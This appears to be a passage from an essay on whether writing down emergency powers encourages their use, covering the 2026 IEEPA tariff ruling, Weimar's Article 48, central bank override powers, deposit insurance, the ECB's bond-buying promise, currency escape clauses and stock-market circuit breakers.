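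This time the Court rejected the argument, ruling by six votes to three on 20 February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, because a power to regulate does not ordinarily include a power to tax. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that the majority treated the 1975 decision as a single, limited opinion and the 1981 case as exceedingly narrow. Three of the six justices also noted that no earlier president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs. They counted this long disuse against the claimed power, which is the opposite of what the loaded-weapon argument predicts.

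The Court ruled on what a president may do in an emergency but did not settle whether a persistent trade deficit counts as one. A future president can therefore still try a similarly broad definition of an emergency to use powers that IEEPA does grant.

The tariffs also stayed in force while the government appealed, even though lower courts had ruled against them in 2025. The government now has to return about $166 billion. It had repaid more than $115 billion by August, according to *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds, American importers are one* (Rogelberg, 2026). In October the Court of International Trade allowed a class action on behalf of importers, and in November their lawyers asked it to order refunds for every importer who paid, more than 330,000 in total. The administration wants to limit refunds to those who sued, and has until 9 December 2026 to respond.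 Few published limits carry a penalty this large, but taxpayers will bear it rather than the officials who chose the tariffs.

### Weimar's Article 48

Jackson returned to emergency powers in 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills without statutory authority. He warned that such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies", the line that opens *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026). One of Jackson's examples was Germany's Weimar Republic, where he thought the emergency power in the 1919 constitution had tempted every government to use it.

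Under Article 48, the president could take the measures necessary to restore public security and order if they were "seriously disturbed or endangered". He could use the armed forces and temporarily suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty and free expression. He had to inform the Reichstag, the elected parliament, without delay and withdraw the measures if it demanded. The article also called for a law to settle the details, but the Reichstag never passed one.

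Historians' usual figures, which vary slightly with what one counts as a separate decree, show two periods of heavy use:

| Period | Decrees under Article 48 |
|---|---|
| 1919 to early 1925, under President Friedrich Ebert | About 136 |
| 1925 to 1929, under President Paul von Hindenburg | Very few |
| 1930 | 5 |
| 1931 | 44 |
| 1932 | 66 |

From 1930 to 1932, the number of laws the Reichstag passed each year fell from 98 to 34 and then to 5. Decrees had largely replaced legislation before Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. A month later, after the Reichstag building burned, President Hindenburg used Article 48 of the Weimar constitution to suspend basic rights across the country, and the Nazi government never restored them.

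The wording of Article 48 did not change, so it cannot by itself explain why use of the power almost stopped in the late 1920s and then surged. Ebert's presidency included attempted coups, uprisings and hyperinflation, while the years of few decrees were calmer. The surge came with the Depression and the breakdown of the governing coalition in March 1930.

Historians have long disagreed about that breakdown. Werner Conze argued in the 1950s that the parties had already become incapable of governing together, so rule by decree was a response to their failure. Karl Dietrich Bracher replied that the option of governing through the president helped to destroy parliamentary government, partly by relieving the parties of the need to compromise. In Bracher's favour, Hindenburg's advisers were planning a cabinet that could rely on Article 48 before the coalition fell. Hindenburg then let the new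 chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, use the power after denying it to his predecessor.

In July 1930 the Reichstag used its right under Article 48 to cancel Brüning's financial decrees. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued new decrees. In the September election the Nazis rose from 12 seats to 107, and the Social Democrats then tolerated Brüning's decrees, partly because they feared another election. The limit in Article 48 failed because the president had a separate power to dissolve the Reichstag, which enforced it.

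By July 1932 the Nazis and Communists together held 319 of the 608 seats, so no majority was possible without one of them. Conze's explanation is stronger for that year than for 1930, when the two parties had far fewer seats and a broad democratic coalition could still have formed a majority. The text probably mattered most in 1930, by giving Hindenburg and Brüning a way to govern without a coalition. Their decision to do so led to the election that made coalitions much harder to form.

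### Separating the text from the circumstances

Officials also abuse powers that nobody has written down. Truman had no statute for his steel seizure, and American presidents have needed none to put informal pressure on the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court stopped Truman within two months, whereas Trump's tariffs lasted a year under a statute that appeared to support them. That fits the idea that a text gives cover, but the cases differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be strong evidence. Removing a text may also leave officials with a vaguer claim to inherent power, which has no expiry date or reporting duty.

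A fair test would compare similar governments facing similar crises, some with a written power and some without. If writing a power down encourages its use, the two groups should differ most in mild crises, because most governments will act in a severe one whether or not the law gives them the power. The following figures are invented to illustrate this pattern.

| Chance that the government takes drastic measures | No written power | Written power, if the text encourages use | Written power, if circumstances decide |
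|---|---|---|---|
| Severe crisis | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| Mild crisis | 5% | 25% | 5% |

To test this view, researchers would have to count all drastic measures, including those with no legal basis. Otherwise a government that merely changed the legal label on its conduct would appear to have become more active. Researchers would also need cases in which countries adopted or repealed written emergency powers for reasons unrelated to the danger they expected. A country that writes emergency powers because it foresees trouble will probably use them more, even if writing them down has no effect.

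The tariff ruling comes close on this last point, because it removed one legal basis on a single day while the president and the trade deficit stayed the same. Trump replaced the worldwide tariffs that day with a 10 per cent surcharge under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. The National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs; Temporary Section 122 Surcharge Now Applies* (2026) explains that this section caps the rate at 15 per cent and the duration at 150 days unless Congress extends it. Trump still wanted tariffs after losing the first legal basis, but the replacement was lower for many countries and had an end date. Because he could turn to another written power, the episode shows how much the terms of such a power can matter, but not what he would have done without one.

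## The view that an announced power seldom has to be used

Counting how often officials use a written power leaves out the times someone changed course because they knew about the power. On this view, those times matter most. A power with no recorded uses may still affect what its targets do every day.

### Threats that succeed

The economist Thomas Schelling set out the underlying idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a book about bargaining between opponents who also share some interests. Someone who makes a threat says he will do something that harms both sides if the other side misbehaves. If the threat works, he never has to carry it out, so making it harms him mainly when it fails. Someone who promises a reward, by contrast, has to provide it when the promise works.

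A threat can work only if the target knows about it and believes it. Belief is harder to secure because, once the target has misbehaved, carrying out the threat only adds to the damage. Schelling studied ways of making threats believable, such as publicly staking one's reputation on them. He distinguished threats from warnings. A person giving a warning announces what they would want to do anyway, so the warning only has to reach the target.

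A government's power to override its central bank usually works as a warning. Ministers will use it if the bank's policy troubles them more than the political row over an override would, so the power can influence the bank even though ministers are not obliged to use it.

### A simple example

Suppose a government wants an interest rate of 3 per cent and its central bank wants 6. The government's loss from a rate *r* is (*r* − 3)², so it loses 4 at a rate of 5 and 9 at a rate of 6. The bank sets the rate first. The government can then accept that rate, or override the bank and set the rate at 3, which brings a political loss of *c*.

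The government overrides only if its loss from the bank's rate is greater than *c*. A bank that knows this chooses the highest rate the government will tolerate, which is 3 + √*c* or 6, whichever is lower. A bank that does not know about the power sets a rate of 6.

| Cost of overriding | Rate if the bank knows of the power | Result if the bank does not know |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, no override | Override, rate falls from 6 to 3 |
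| 1 | 4, no override | Override, rate falls from 6 to 3 |
| 4 | 5, no override | Override, rate falls from 6 to 3 |
| 9 or more | 6, no override | 6, no override |

In this example, the government overrides the bank only when the bank doesn't know about the power. When the bank does know, the power still changes the rate unless *c* is 9 or more.

The bank gains most from knowing *c*. When *c* is 4, the government loses 4 whether it tolerates a rate of 5 or overrides a rate of 6, but the bank gets 5 in the first case and 3 in the second.

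A duty to publish each override protects the bank by raising *c*, the amount ministers lose by overriding it. Suppose ministers could override the bank with a private telephone call, and *c* were 1. The bank would set a rate of 4. If the law made them put the order and the bank's objections before parliament, *c* might rise to 4 and the bank could set a rate of 5. The duty affects the rate even though ministers never issue an order that they would have to publish.

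This protection works only if ministers have no easier way to influence the bank than the formal procedure. If they can get the same result by private pressure at a cost of 1, the bank will still set 4, however demanding the formal procedure is.

### Lohmann's model

In a 1992 model, Susanne Lohmann explains why a government might give up control of monetary policy but keep the power to take it back at some loss to itself. The government would like more output than the economy can sustain. Workers and firms know this and build higher inflation into wages, so the country ends up with more inflation and no extra output. A "conservative" central banker, who dislikes inflation more than the government does, reduces the problem but does too little to protect output when a severe shock hits.

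In the model, the government first chooses the central banker and the loss, *c*, that it will incur if it overrides him. Workers and firms then set wages according to the inflation they expect. After a shock hits output, the banker chooses a rate of inflation, and the government either accepts it or incurs *c* and chooses its own.

In an example with invented numbers, *z* is the size of the shock and π is the inflation rate. The government's loss is (π − *z* − 2)² + π², where the first term reflects lost output and the second the harm from inflation. The 2 is the sum of expected inflation, 0.5, and the extra output the government wants, 1.5. The banker's loss is (π − *z* − 2)² + 3π², because he gives inflation three times the weight the government does.

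The government would choose inflation of (*z* + 2)/2, and the banker would choose (*z* + 2)/4. If the banker departs from the government's choice, the government loses twice the square of the difference. With *c* = 2, it therefore accepts any rate within one percentage point of its own choice.

| Shock | Inflation the government wants | Inflation the banker wants | Inflation the banker sets |
|---|---|---|---|
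| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The central banker follows his own preference for shocks of up to 2. For larger shocks, he concedes just enough to avoid an override. Debelle and Fischer note in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* that he responds proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones.

If large shocks are rare, average inflation stays close to 0.5 per cent. If the government ran monetary policy itself, workers and firms would expect 1.5 per cent inflation, and average output would be no higher. Lohmann concluded that the best penalty for overriding the banker is above zero but not unlimited. With no penalty, the government is back in control and expected inflation rises, while an unlimited penalty lets the banker ignore even an extreme shock. In a working-paper version, *Optimal Commitment in Monetary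 Policy*, the government can dismiss the banker if it accepts a penalty, and the effect is similar.

### Where the model can fail

The prediction that overrides never happen depends on the bank knowing how much the government will tolerate. Geraats (2007), in *Political Pressures and Monetary Mystique*, points out that overrides could happen if the bank were uncertain about the government's preferences.

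In the interest-rate example, let *c* be 4 and the bank's loss be (*r* − 6)². Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the government wants a rate of 2 and will override any rate above 4. Setting 4 is safe and gives the bank a loss of 4. Setting 5 gives it a loss of 1 if the government accepts, and 16 if the government overrides and imposes 2, for an average of 2.5. The bank therefore sets 5, and the government overrides it one time in ten. If the chance were 50 per cent, the average loss from setting 5 would be 8.5, so the bank would set 4. Constructive ambiguity can thus make a target more careful or lead to a use of the power that neither side wanted.

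Geraats also finds that a bank can protect itself by keeping economic information secret. If ministers cannot see the shocks the bank is responding to, they cannot tell whether a tight policy reflects the bank's preferences or the state of the economy. This makes them more reluctant to intervene, even if overriding the bank would do them no direct political harm. Her example is the US Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker, whose "monetary veil" from 1979 helped discourage Congress from intervening during a painful fight against inflation. So although publishing the rules for an override can protect a bank, publishing its economic data can make ministers more willing to intervene.

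Evidence for the model's premise is easier to find than for the effect of the threat. Debelle and Fischer found that countries with more independent central banks had, on average, lost more output in recessions since the early 1960s. This fits the idea that a bank can be too independent, although Debelle and Fischer warn that countries also face different shocks.

Nobody can observe *c* directly, so the threat itself is hard to test. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1998), in *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness*, discuss one attempt. The economist Alex Cukierman had built on Lohmann's work to predict which countries would give their central banks more independence, defined as the cost of overriding them. Two other researchers tested and rejected his predictions, but they used legal indices of how strongly the law committed each bank to fighting inflation, so they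 may not have measured the cost of overriding it.

### Australia's unused override

Australia's override grew out of a deadlock during the Depression. In 1931 the Labor treasurer, Edward Theodore, wanted the Commonwealth Bank, then the country's central bank, to finance public works, but its chairman, Sir Robert Gibson, refused. No procedure existed to settle the dispute, and Theodore eventually backed down, as The Conversation recounts. A royal commission later recommended that the government prevail in such conflicts. Parliament wrote that principle into law in 1945 and kept it in the Reserve Bank Act of 1959.

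Section 11 of that Act requires the two sides to try to agree. Morris (2025), in *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia*, describes what happens if they cannot. The bank gives the treasurer a statement of its position, and the treasurer may then recommend a policy to the governor-general, who acts on ministers' advice. If the governor-general orders the bank to adopt a policy, the treasurer must tell the bank that the government accepts responsibility for it, and must put the order and both sides' explanations before each House of Parliament.

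No government has ever used the power, according to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee (2024). One explanation is that the procedure is "politically demanding", as the government and the bank's incoming governor put it in a joint statement in 1996. They said that this reinforced the bank's independence. This is the same argument as in the example, where the duty to publish raises *c*.

However, ministers have privately threatened to use section 11. Morris reports that Paul Keating, a former Labor treasurer and prime minister, once threatened to invoke it to make the bank raise interest rates. Keating says the threat worked, but his account is weak evidence of what moved the bank because he made the threat himself. John Howard, a Liberal prime minister, threatened to use it to influence bank lending.

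*Treasurer must wield power, rein in the RBA*, an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations, says the power has been used once, in 1960, when the treasurer, Harold Holt, refused to let the bank's governor, Nugget Coombs, raise rates. The bank considered invoking the Act's procedure for disputes. If the Senate committee is right that no government has used section 11, Holt prevailed without a formal order.

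In 2023 an independent review, *An RBA fit for the future*, recommended abolishing the override. The reviewers argued that its existence threatened the independence of monetary policy, and that countries whose governments had intervened in it had suffered higher inflation. They added that few other countries had such a power and that Parliament could still intervene by passing a law. Lohmann's model gives the reviewers some support, because in it the threat of an override raises average inflation even if the government never carries it out.

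Two former governors wanted to keep the power, Johnston reported in *Former governors want power to overrule RBA to stay*. Ian Macfarlane thought section 11 would be valuable for the irreconcilable disputes that arise "once or twice a century". Bernie Fraser expected that without it, governments would find other ways to limit the bank's independence. His argument depends on private pressure being easier to apply without section 11, because a governor could no longer tell the treasurer to use the formal procedure and defend the decision in Parliament.

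The governor at the time, Michele Bullock, told senators that she was "reasonably agnostic" about repeal and did not believe that section 11 affected how the board operated. The Australian Greens quoted her in a report opposing repeal, but her evidence weakens the claim that the power disciplines the bank. If she was right, either the board expected the consequences of using section 11 to deter the government, or the board and the government wanted much the same policy. But a governor has a reason to deny that she sets rates with the treasurer's reaction in mind.

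The government gave up on repeal in 2024. The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, offered the opposition a version of the override that could be used only in emergencies, not over mere differences of opinion (Johnston, *Door opens for long-delayed Reserve Bank reforms*, 2024). He then made a deal with the Greens that kept the override, but did not agree to their earlier demand that he use it to cut interest rates (AAP, *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light*). The Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* received assent that November. Under the Act, members of the bank's new monetary policy board must not take direction from anyone, but Morris notes that this is subject to the rest of the law, so the override still prevails.

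### Britain and Canada

In Britain, the Treasury must publish an order under section 19 but not a direction under the 1946 power. Even so, fear of a public row was enough to stop Alistair Darling from using the 1946 power in 2007. This suggests that publication rules alone don't determine how hard it is to override the central bank, since a dispute with a prominent central banker is likely to become public whatever the statute says.

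Darling's decision also shows that non-use can be misleading as evidence of deterrence. The power had no recorded use that year because overriding the Bank would have been too damaging, and there is no sign that the possibility of being overridden influenced the Bank.

Canada adopted its directive power after a dispute that the government had no good way to resolve. James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada, kept monetary policy tight in the late 1950s and criticised the government's economic policies in public speeches. In 1961 the finance minister, Donald Fleming, asked him to resign. Coyne refused, so the government introduced a bill declaring his post vacant. The House of Commons passed the bill, but the Senate rejected it after giving Coyne a hearing, and he then resigned.

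His successor, Louis Rasminsky, made his terms public when he took the job. The bank would be responsible for monetary policy, but a government that seriously disagreed should be able to direct it, and a governor who could not accept the direction should resign. Parliament put the directive power into law in 1967, and no minister has used it.

The Coyne affair supports Fraser's prediction that governments without a formal override will improvise. It also suggests why the directive protects the bank. A minister who issues one must publish it, and the governor will probably resign, which would alarm financial markets. But governments also choose the governor and can wait for a term to end, so the lack of a directive since 1967 does not prove that this threat restrains either side. The Liberal government elected in 1993 replaced John Crow, who was closely associated with a strict policy on inflation,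 when his term ended the following year.

### Deposit insurance

Some announced powers are meant to reassure people who fear one another's reactions. The standard model is in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, published by Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig in 1983. A bank takes deposits that people can withdraw at any time and puts the money into investments that pay well only if it holds them to the end. Even a sound bank can then fail because its depositors expect it to.

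Suppose 100 people each deposit 1 unit in a bank. The bank's investments return 1 for each unit if it sells them early and 2 if it waits. The bank promises 1.25 units to anyone who withdraws early, and 20 depositors need their money early. Paying them takes 25 units. The other 75 grow to 150, so each of the 80 who wait receives 1.875.

If everyone withdraws early, the bank runs out of money after paying 80 people, and the last 20 get nothing. In this example, a depositor who expects more than 60 people to withdraw does better by joining them. Everyone waiting and everyone running are both stable outcomes, because people do what they expect the others to do.

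A government can rule out the bad outcome by guaranteeing that those who wait will receive their 1.875. They then have no reason to run, only the 20 withdraw, and the guarantee costs nothing. The bank could also do this by announcing that it will stop paying after 20 withdrawals, because everyone would know that the other 75 units were safe. That works only if the bank knows how many people need cash. If 30 do, it turns away 10 of them. Neither measure would work if depositors did not know about it.

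The guarantee is a promise in the sense used here, since the government says it will pay whenever the bank cannot. Permission to pay might not be enough, because a depositor who thinks the government may decide not to pay still has a reason to withdraw money before other depositors do.

The run on Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, shows the difference a full guarantee can make. In September 2007 customers queued outside its branches after news that it had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Britain already had deposit insurance, but it covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90 per cent of the next £33,000. On the fourth day of the run, Alistair Darling, the Chancellor, announced that the government would guarantee all existing deposits, and the queues soon disappeared. The timing strongly suggests that the guarantee ended them, though the Bank of England's loans also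 mattered because they let Northern Rock keep paying depositors.

American deposit insurance began in 1934. More than 9,000 banks had failed in the previous four years, but only nine insured banks failed in the scheme's first year. Some of this improvement had other causes, since the government had closed all the banks in March 1933 and let the sounder ones reopen first.

Deposit insurance stops runs on sound banks, but it does not prevent losses on bad loans. During the savings and loan crisis, many American mortgage lenders that were already insolvent kept attracting insured deposits and made risky investments with them. The crisis cost taxpayers about $124 billion between 1986 and 1995. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, the guarantee costs little because the bank's investments are sound and only depositors' fear threatens it. If the guarantee encourages bad investments, the government will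 have to pay.

### The European Central Bank's promise to buy bonds

A government that borrows heavily can face something like a bank run. If investors expect it to default, they demand higher interest, which makes default more likely. In July 2012 Spain's ten-year borrowing costs passed 7 per cent, and investors feared that Spain and Italy might be forced out of the euro.

On 26 July Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said that the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, within its mandate. On 6 September it published the terms of a new programme, Outright Monetary Transactions, for buying the bonds of governments in trouble:

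- The government had to be in a programme with the euro area's rescue fund and comply with its conditions on economic policy.
- The ECB would concentrate on bonds with one to three years left to run, and set no limit in advance on the amount.
- It would accept the same treatment as private investors if the government defaulted.
- It kept full discretion over when to start, continue and stop, and would publish its holdings regularly.

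The ECB has never bought a bond under its Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT) programme. In *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements*, Carlo Altavilla, Domenico Giannone and Michele Lenza estimated the programme's effect from how bond yields moved around the key announcements, after allowing for other economic news. The announcements lowered Italian and Spanish two-year yields by about two percentage points and left German and French yields almost unchanged. A general improvement in investors' mood would not explain that pattern well, because the fall was in the extra interest they demanded from the two countries at risk.

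Under an earlier programme, the ECB bought about €220 billion of bonds issued by troubled countries, including Italy and Spain, between 2010 and 2012. It called the purchases temporary and limited, and did not publish the conditions under which it would buy. Yields fell after some of the purchases but then rose again. Announcing a power to buy without limit did more to lower yields than these purchases had, although the euro area leaders' agreement in June 2012 to supervise banks jointly may also have helped.

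There is much better evidence that announcing the power works than that publishing its trigger does. Bond yields began to fall after Draghi's speech, six weeks before the ECB published the conditions. Even if a government met every condition, the ECB could still refuse to buy its bonds. Investors apparently believed that the ECB would act because the collapse of the euro would be a disaster for the ECB itself, which made Draghi's statement a credible warning in Schelling's terms.

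Publishing the terms also let opponents challenge the power before the ECB used it. German politicians and academics took the programme to their Constitutional Court, which referred the case to the European Court of Justice. The European court ruled in 2015 that the programme was lawful. If it had ruled against the programme, investors would have learned that the ECB could not do what it had announced.

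Economists have also argued that announcing an escape clause can make the crisis it was written for more likely, but in this case yields fell.

### What non-use can mean

The main evidence offered for this view is that announced powers go unused, but at least two other explanations fit that evidence. Everyone may know that the holder will not use the power. Or the holder may get its way through private threats that never appear in the official record. If each explanation makes non-use almost certain, even 60 years of it gives no reason to prefer one explanation to another.

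Other evidence can separate them:

| Evidence | Successful deterrence | Dead letter | Quiet pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The power becomes known, or easier to use | Target gives more ground | No change | Little change if private pressure is already cheaper |
| Internal records | Target discusses what the holder would tolerate | Target ignores the power | Threats, telephone calls and bargains |
| A serious disagreement | Target adjusts without being asked | Target goes ahead and the holder does nothing | Target changes course after contact with the holder |

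The ECB's programme passes the test in the first row, because yields fell when investors learned of it. They would not have fallen if investors had thought the ECB would never use the programme, and the ECB could hardly have pressured thousands of investors privately. A similar test is possible when a government announces a deposit guarantee during a bank run.

The records of central-bank overrides are more mixed. Keating's threat and Holt's refusal look like quiet pressure. Darling's restraint in 2007 suggests that the power was a dead letter, as does Bullock's evidence, if taken at face value. Clear examples of a bank changing its policy because it foresaw an override are harder to find, perhaps because they are rare or because a bank has no reason to record them. Testing for this would require minutes or staff papers in which officials discussed the treasurer's likely reaction before any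 minister had called.

A researcher should also look for periods when the government and the central bank wanted very different policies. If governments appoint central bankers who share their views, the bank will seldom approach the point at which ministers would override it, and the threat will have little effect on its decisions. In the interest-rate example, a bank that wanted 4 would set 4 whether *c* was 1, 4 or 100.

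Australia's attempt to repeal section 11 offers one possible test. If investors thought the power made higher inflation more likely, their long-term inflation expectations should have fallen when the review proposed abolishing it in April 2023, and risen when the government agreed to keep it. But the review made 51 recommendations at once, and any effect of a power unused since 1959 might be too small to separate from the effects of the others.

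## The view that published thresholds bring emergencies on

A deposit guarantee calms savers because they gain nothing by acting before the government does. But many other emergency powers impose losses on anyone still exposed when they are used. People who know about such a power have a reason to protect themselves early, and their precautions can cause the emergency. One version of this argument concerns fixed exchange rates, which governments promise to defend but can abandon in a crisis.

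### Exchange rates with an escape clause

An escape clause allows a government with a fixed exchange rate, or peg, to devalue its currency in exceptional times. In *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1991; journal version 1997), the economist Maurice Obstfeld examined whether such a clause is better than a rate that can never change. His main example was the European Monetary System, whose members could realign currencies that came under stress.

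A simplified version with invented numbers shows the danger. A government in a recession loses (2 + *e*)² if it holds the peg, where 2 is the severity of the recession and *e* is the devaluation people expect. An expected devaluation makes the peg more painful to hold because workers demand higher wages in advance and employers then hire fewer of them. If the government abandons the peg, it loses 9 whatever people expect, and the currency falls by 2.

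If nobody expects a devaluation, the government's loss from holding the peg is 4, and it holds the peg. If everyone expects a devaluation of 2, the loss from holding is 16, and the government abandons the peg. Whichever expectation people hold proves correct. The table covers recessions of different severity.

| Severity of the recession | Cost of holding if *e* = 0 | Cost of holding if *e* = 2 | Result when leaving costs 9 |
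|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 6.25 | Peg survives |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | Depends on what people expect |
| 4 | 16 | 36 | Peg breaks |

Expectations determine whether a country devalues only when severity is between 1 and 3. Below 1, expecting a devaluation does not cause one, and above 3 the country will devalue even if nobody expects it to.

Raising the penalty for leaving the peg from 9 to 25 would protect the peg in the middle row. But in the deep recession of the last row, the government would then keep the peg whenever people expected it to, even though devaluing might be better for the country.

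In Obstfeld's full model, the political cost of devaluing is set at exactly the level that would make a government devalue only when it should. Even so, one of his examples has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Expected devaluation per period | Chance of devaluation | Loss (permanently fixed rate = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.39% | 13% | 0.87 |
| Middle | 3.0% | 83% | 2.40 |
| Worst | 4.4% | 99% | 3.29 |

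Obstfeld gives the first probability, and the other two follow from his assumptions about shocks. In the best outcome, the escape clause improves on a permanently fixed rate. In the worst, people set wages believing that a devaluation is almost certain, and the government devalues to avoid the unemployment those wages would cause.

Secrecy would not solve this problem, because investors know any government can abandon a peg, whether or not a treaty allows it. The problem arises because the government decides for itself when to use the clause. If a binding rule allowed devaluation only after an outside shock of a stated size, investors could not trigger a devaluation by expecting one. Obstfeld treats that rule as a benchmark, since he doubts anyone could enforce it. His argument is therefore strongest against a permission whose use depends on how much pressure the holder is under.

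In a later paper, *The Logic of Currency Crises*, Obstfeld argued that older theories explained little about the crisis of 1992–93 in the European Exchange Rate Mechanism because they ignored how governments respond to markets. Britain's exit can be explained largely without self-fulfilling expectations, since the country was already in a recession that made high interest rates hard to bear. France is a better example of the role such expectations can play. Its inflation was lower than Germany's, but speculators attacked the franc until August 1993, when European governments widened the permitted range for most currencies from 2.25 to 15 per cent on either side of their central rates. The franc then fell only modestly and was back in its old range within months. Still, unemployment in France was high, so investors had some reason to think the government would want to cut interest rates.

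### The magnet effect

Many stock exchanges have a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading across the market once prices fall by a stated percentage. The halt is meant to give investors time to think, but the prospect of one may frighten them into selling before it starts. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) describes this "magnet effect" as heavier trading and larger price swings near a limit, because traders worry about being stuck with their shares. In a 1994 paper, *Circuit breakers and market volatility*, Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory that traders bring forward sales they would rather have spread out, which makes prices more volatile and the halt more likely.

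Suppose selling in a hurry costs a trader 1, while being caught by a halt costs 6. The trader sells as soon as the chance of a halt is above one in six. Each hurried sale lowers the price and makes a halt more likely for everyone else, much as expecting a devaluation makes a currency peg harder to hold.

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A fall of 5 per cent in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index was down 5 per cent soon after one o'clock. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7 per cent in about seven minutes. On 7 January the market hit both thresholds within half an hour of opening, the second a minute or two after the halt ended. Regulators suspended the rule that night.

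Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including poor economic news and a falling currency. The index also fell by about 5 per cent on 11 January and 6 per cent on 26 January, when the circuit breaker was no longer in force. So the rule probably did not create the selling pressure, but the index's rapid fall through the last two percentage points after each halt is consistent with the magnet effect.

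American circuit breakers have thresholds further apart, at falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent. They halted trading four times between 9 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the market did not fall as far as 13 per cent on any of those days. This suggests that China put its thresholds too close together, although the two markets differ in many other ways.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains how a trading halt can affect prices well before it happens. In the paper's model, optimistic investors borrow to buy shares from pessimistic ones. Because they are in debt, the optimists cannot risk being unable to sell, so they have to cut their holdings before trading stops. The pessimists will buy only at a low price, and the market falls towards that price as it nears the threshold for a halt. In a 2017 version of the paper, having a circuit breaker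 makes the market more likely to reach the threshold.

They found the predicted rise in volatility in data on American stock-index futures from 2013 to 2020. But in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), they say that a halt can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on whether those investors trade mainly to share risk or to speculate irrationally.

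Other researchers have found no magnet effect, or the opposite. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* reports that trading calmed as individual shares approached their daily limits. Global Trading reported that a study by the World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before market-wide halts. The federation represents the exchanges that operate circuit breakers, so it has an interest in the result. Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that halts made prices more volatile immediately after reopening but also brought in buyers for the shares that had fallen most, and concluded that halts helped to stabilise the market.

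A fair test is difficult because a market approaches its threshold only when something has already gone badly wrong, and volatility would be high then even without a circuit breaker. The calming effect is also plausible. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy points out that traders who know they could be stuck may avoid placing the orders that would cause a halt. A magnet effect is possible, and China's rule probably had one, but the evidence does not support a general claim that circuit breakers cause the crashes they are meant to stop.

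In the model from *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a trading halt attracts prices less when it is triggered by a given level of volatility than when it is triggered by a given price.

### Stopping just short of the line

A target can also learn from a published threshold how much it can get away with. Thomas Schelling later illustrated the problem with a child who has been told not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and no single step clearly breaks the rule.

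Businesses behave in a similar way. Many French labour regulations apply to firms with at least 50 employees, and economists have found an unusually large number of firms with 49. An AI developer could likewise keep a model just below a threshold in an AI bill.

The central bank in the earlier interest-rate example also stopped just short of the threshold when it set the highest rate the government would tolerate. That counted as successful deterrence, because the government had decided it could accept that rate. Stopping short is a problem when conduct just below the threshold is nearly as harmful as conduct just above it, or when many targets each stay below the threshold but together do serious harm. Lowering the threshold may help, but the holder of the power must then be willing to use it in response to smaller offences.

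### Lending to failing banks

Some holders of emergency powers respond by staying deliberately vague about when they would use them, an approach known as constructive ambiguity. Central banks have often been vague about whether they would rescue a bank, because a bank that is sure of a rescue has less reason to be careful.

Suppose a bank is considering a loan with an 80 per cent chance of earning 2 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 12. On average, the loan loses 0.8. But if a rescue would cover the loss, the bank's owners can expect to profit from the loan when they think the chance of a rescue is above one in three. A promise to rescue the bank therefore encourages the loan. Refusing to say whether there will be a rescue discourages it only if the owners think the chance is below one in three, and the owners of a very large bank may think it is higher.

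Depositors and other lenders need the opposite message, because doubts about a rescue can start a run. In his 1873 book *Lombard Street*, Walter Bagehot wanted the Bank of England to make clear in advance that it would lend freely in a panic, at a high rate of interest and against good security. These conditions were meant to exclude insolvent banks, so the Bank could announce the policy without promising to save everyone.

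Mervyn King, then Governor of the Bank of England, warned members of Parliament on 12 September 2007 that supporting banks in trouble would encourage them to take more risks. The run on Northern Rock began two days later. The warning came too late to change Northern Rock's lending, and it gave depositors no reason to be confident.

The United States had a worse experience the following year. The Federal Reserve helped finance the rescue of Bear Stearns in March 2008. Many investors then expected similar help for Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, but it went bankrupt on 15 September. The Fed agreed to rescue the insurer AIG the next day. Officials later said they had lacked the legal authority to save Lehman because it could not offer enough good collateral, a claim the economist Laurence Ball disputes. At the time, investors could not work out what policy connected the three decisions,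 and many withdrew money from institutions that might fail next.

The European Central Bank was vague about when it would buy bonds under its 2012 programme, but this did less harm because investors had little doubt that it would act.

### Should a governor-general's powers be written down?

In Australia, Canada and New Zealand, a governor-general represents the monarch and nearly always follows ministers' advice. In rare cases the governor-general can act without it, for example by dismissing a prime minister or refusing to call an early election. Unwritten conventions govern these reserve powers, and experts disagree about what some of the conventions require.

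The constitutional lawyer Anne Twomey argues in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* that few politicians have pushed the rules to their limits because nobody knows where the limits are. She also thinks that a complete code would do damage in circumstances its authors had not foreseen. Other opponents of codification fear that it would draw the governor-general into political disputes and allow people to challenge decisions in court.

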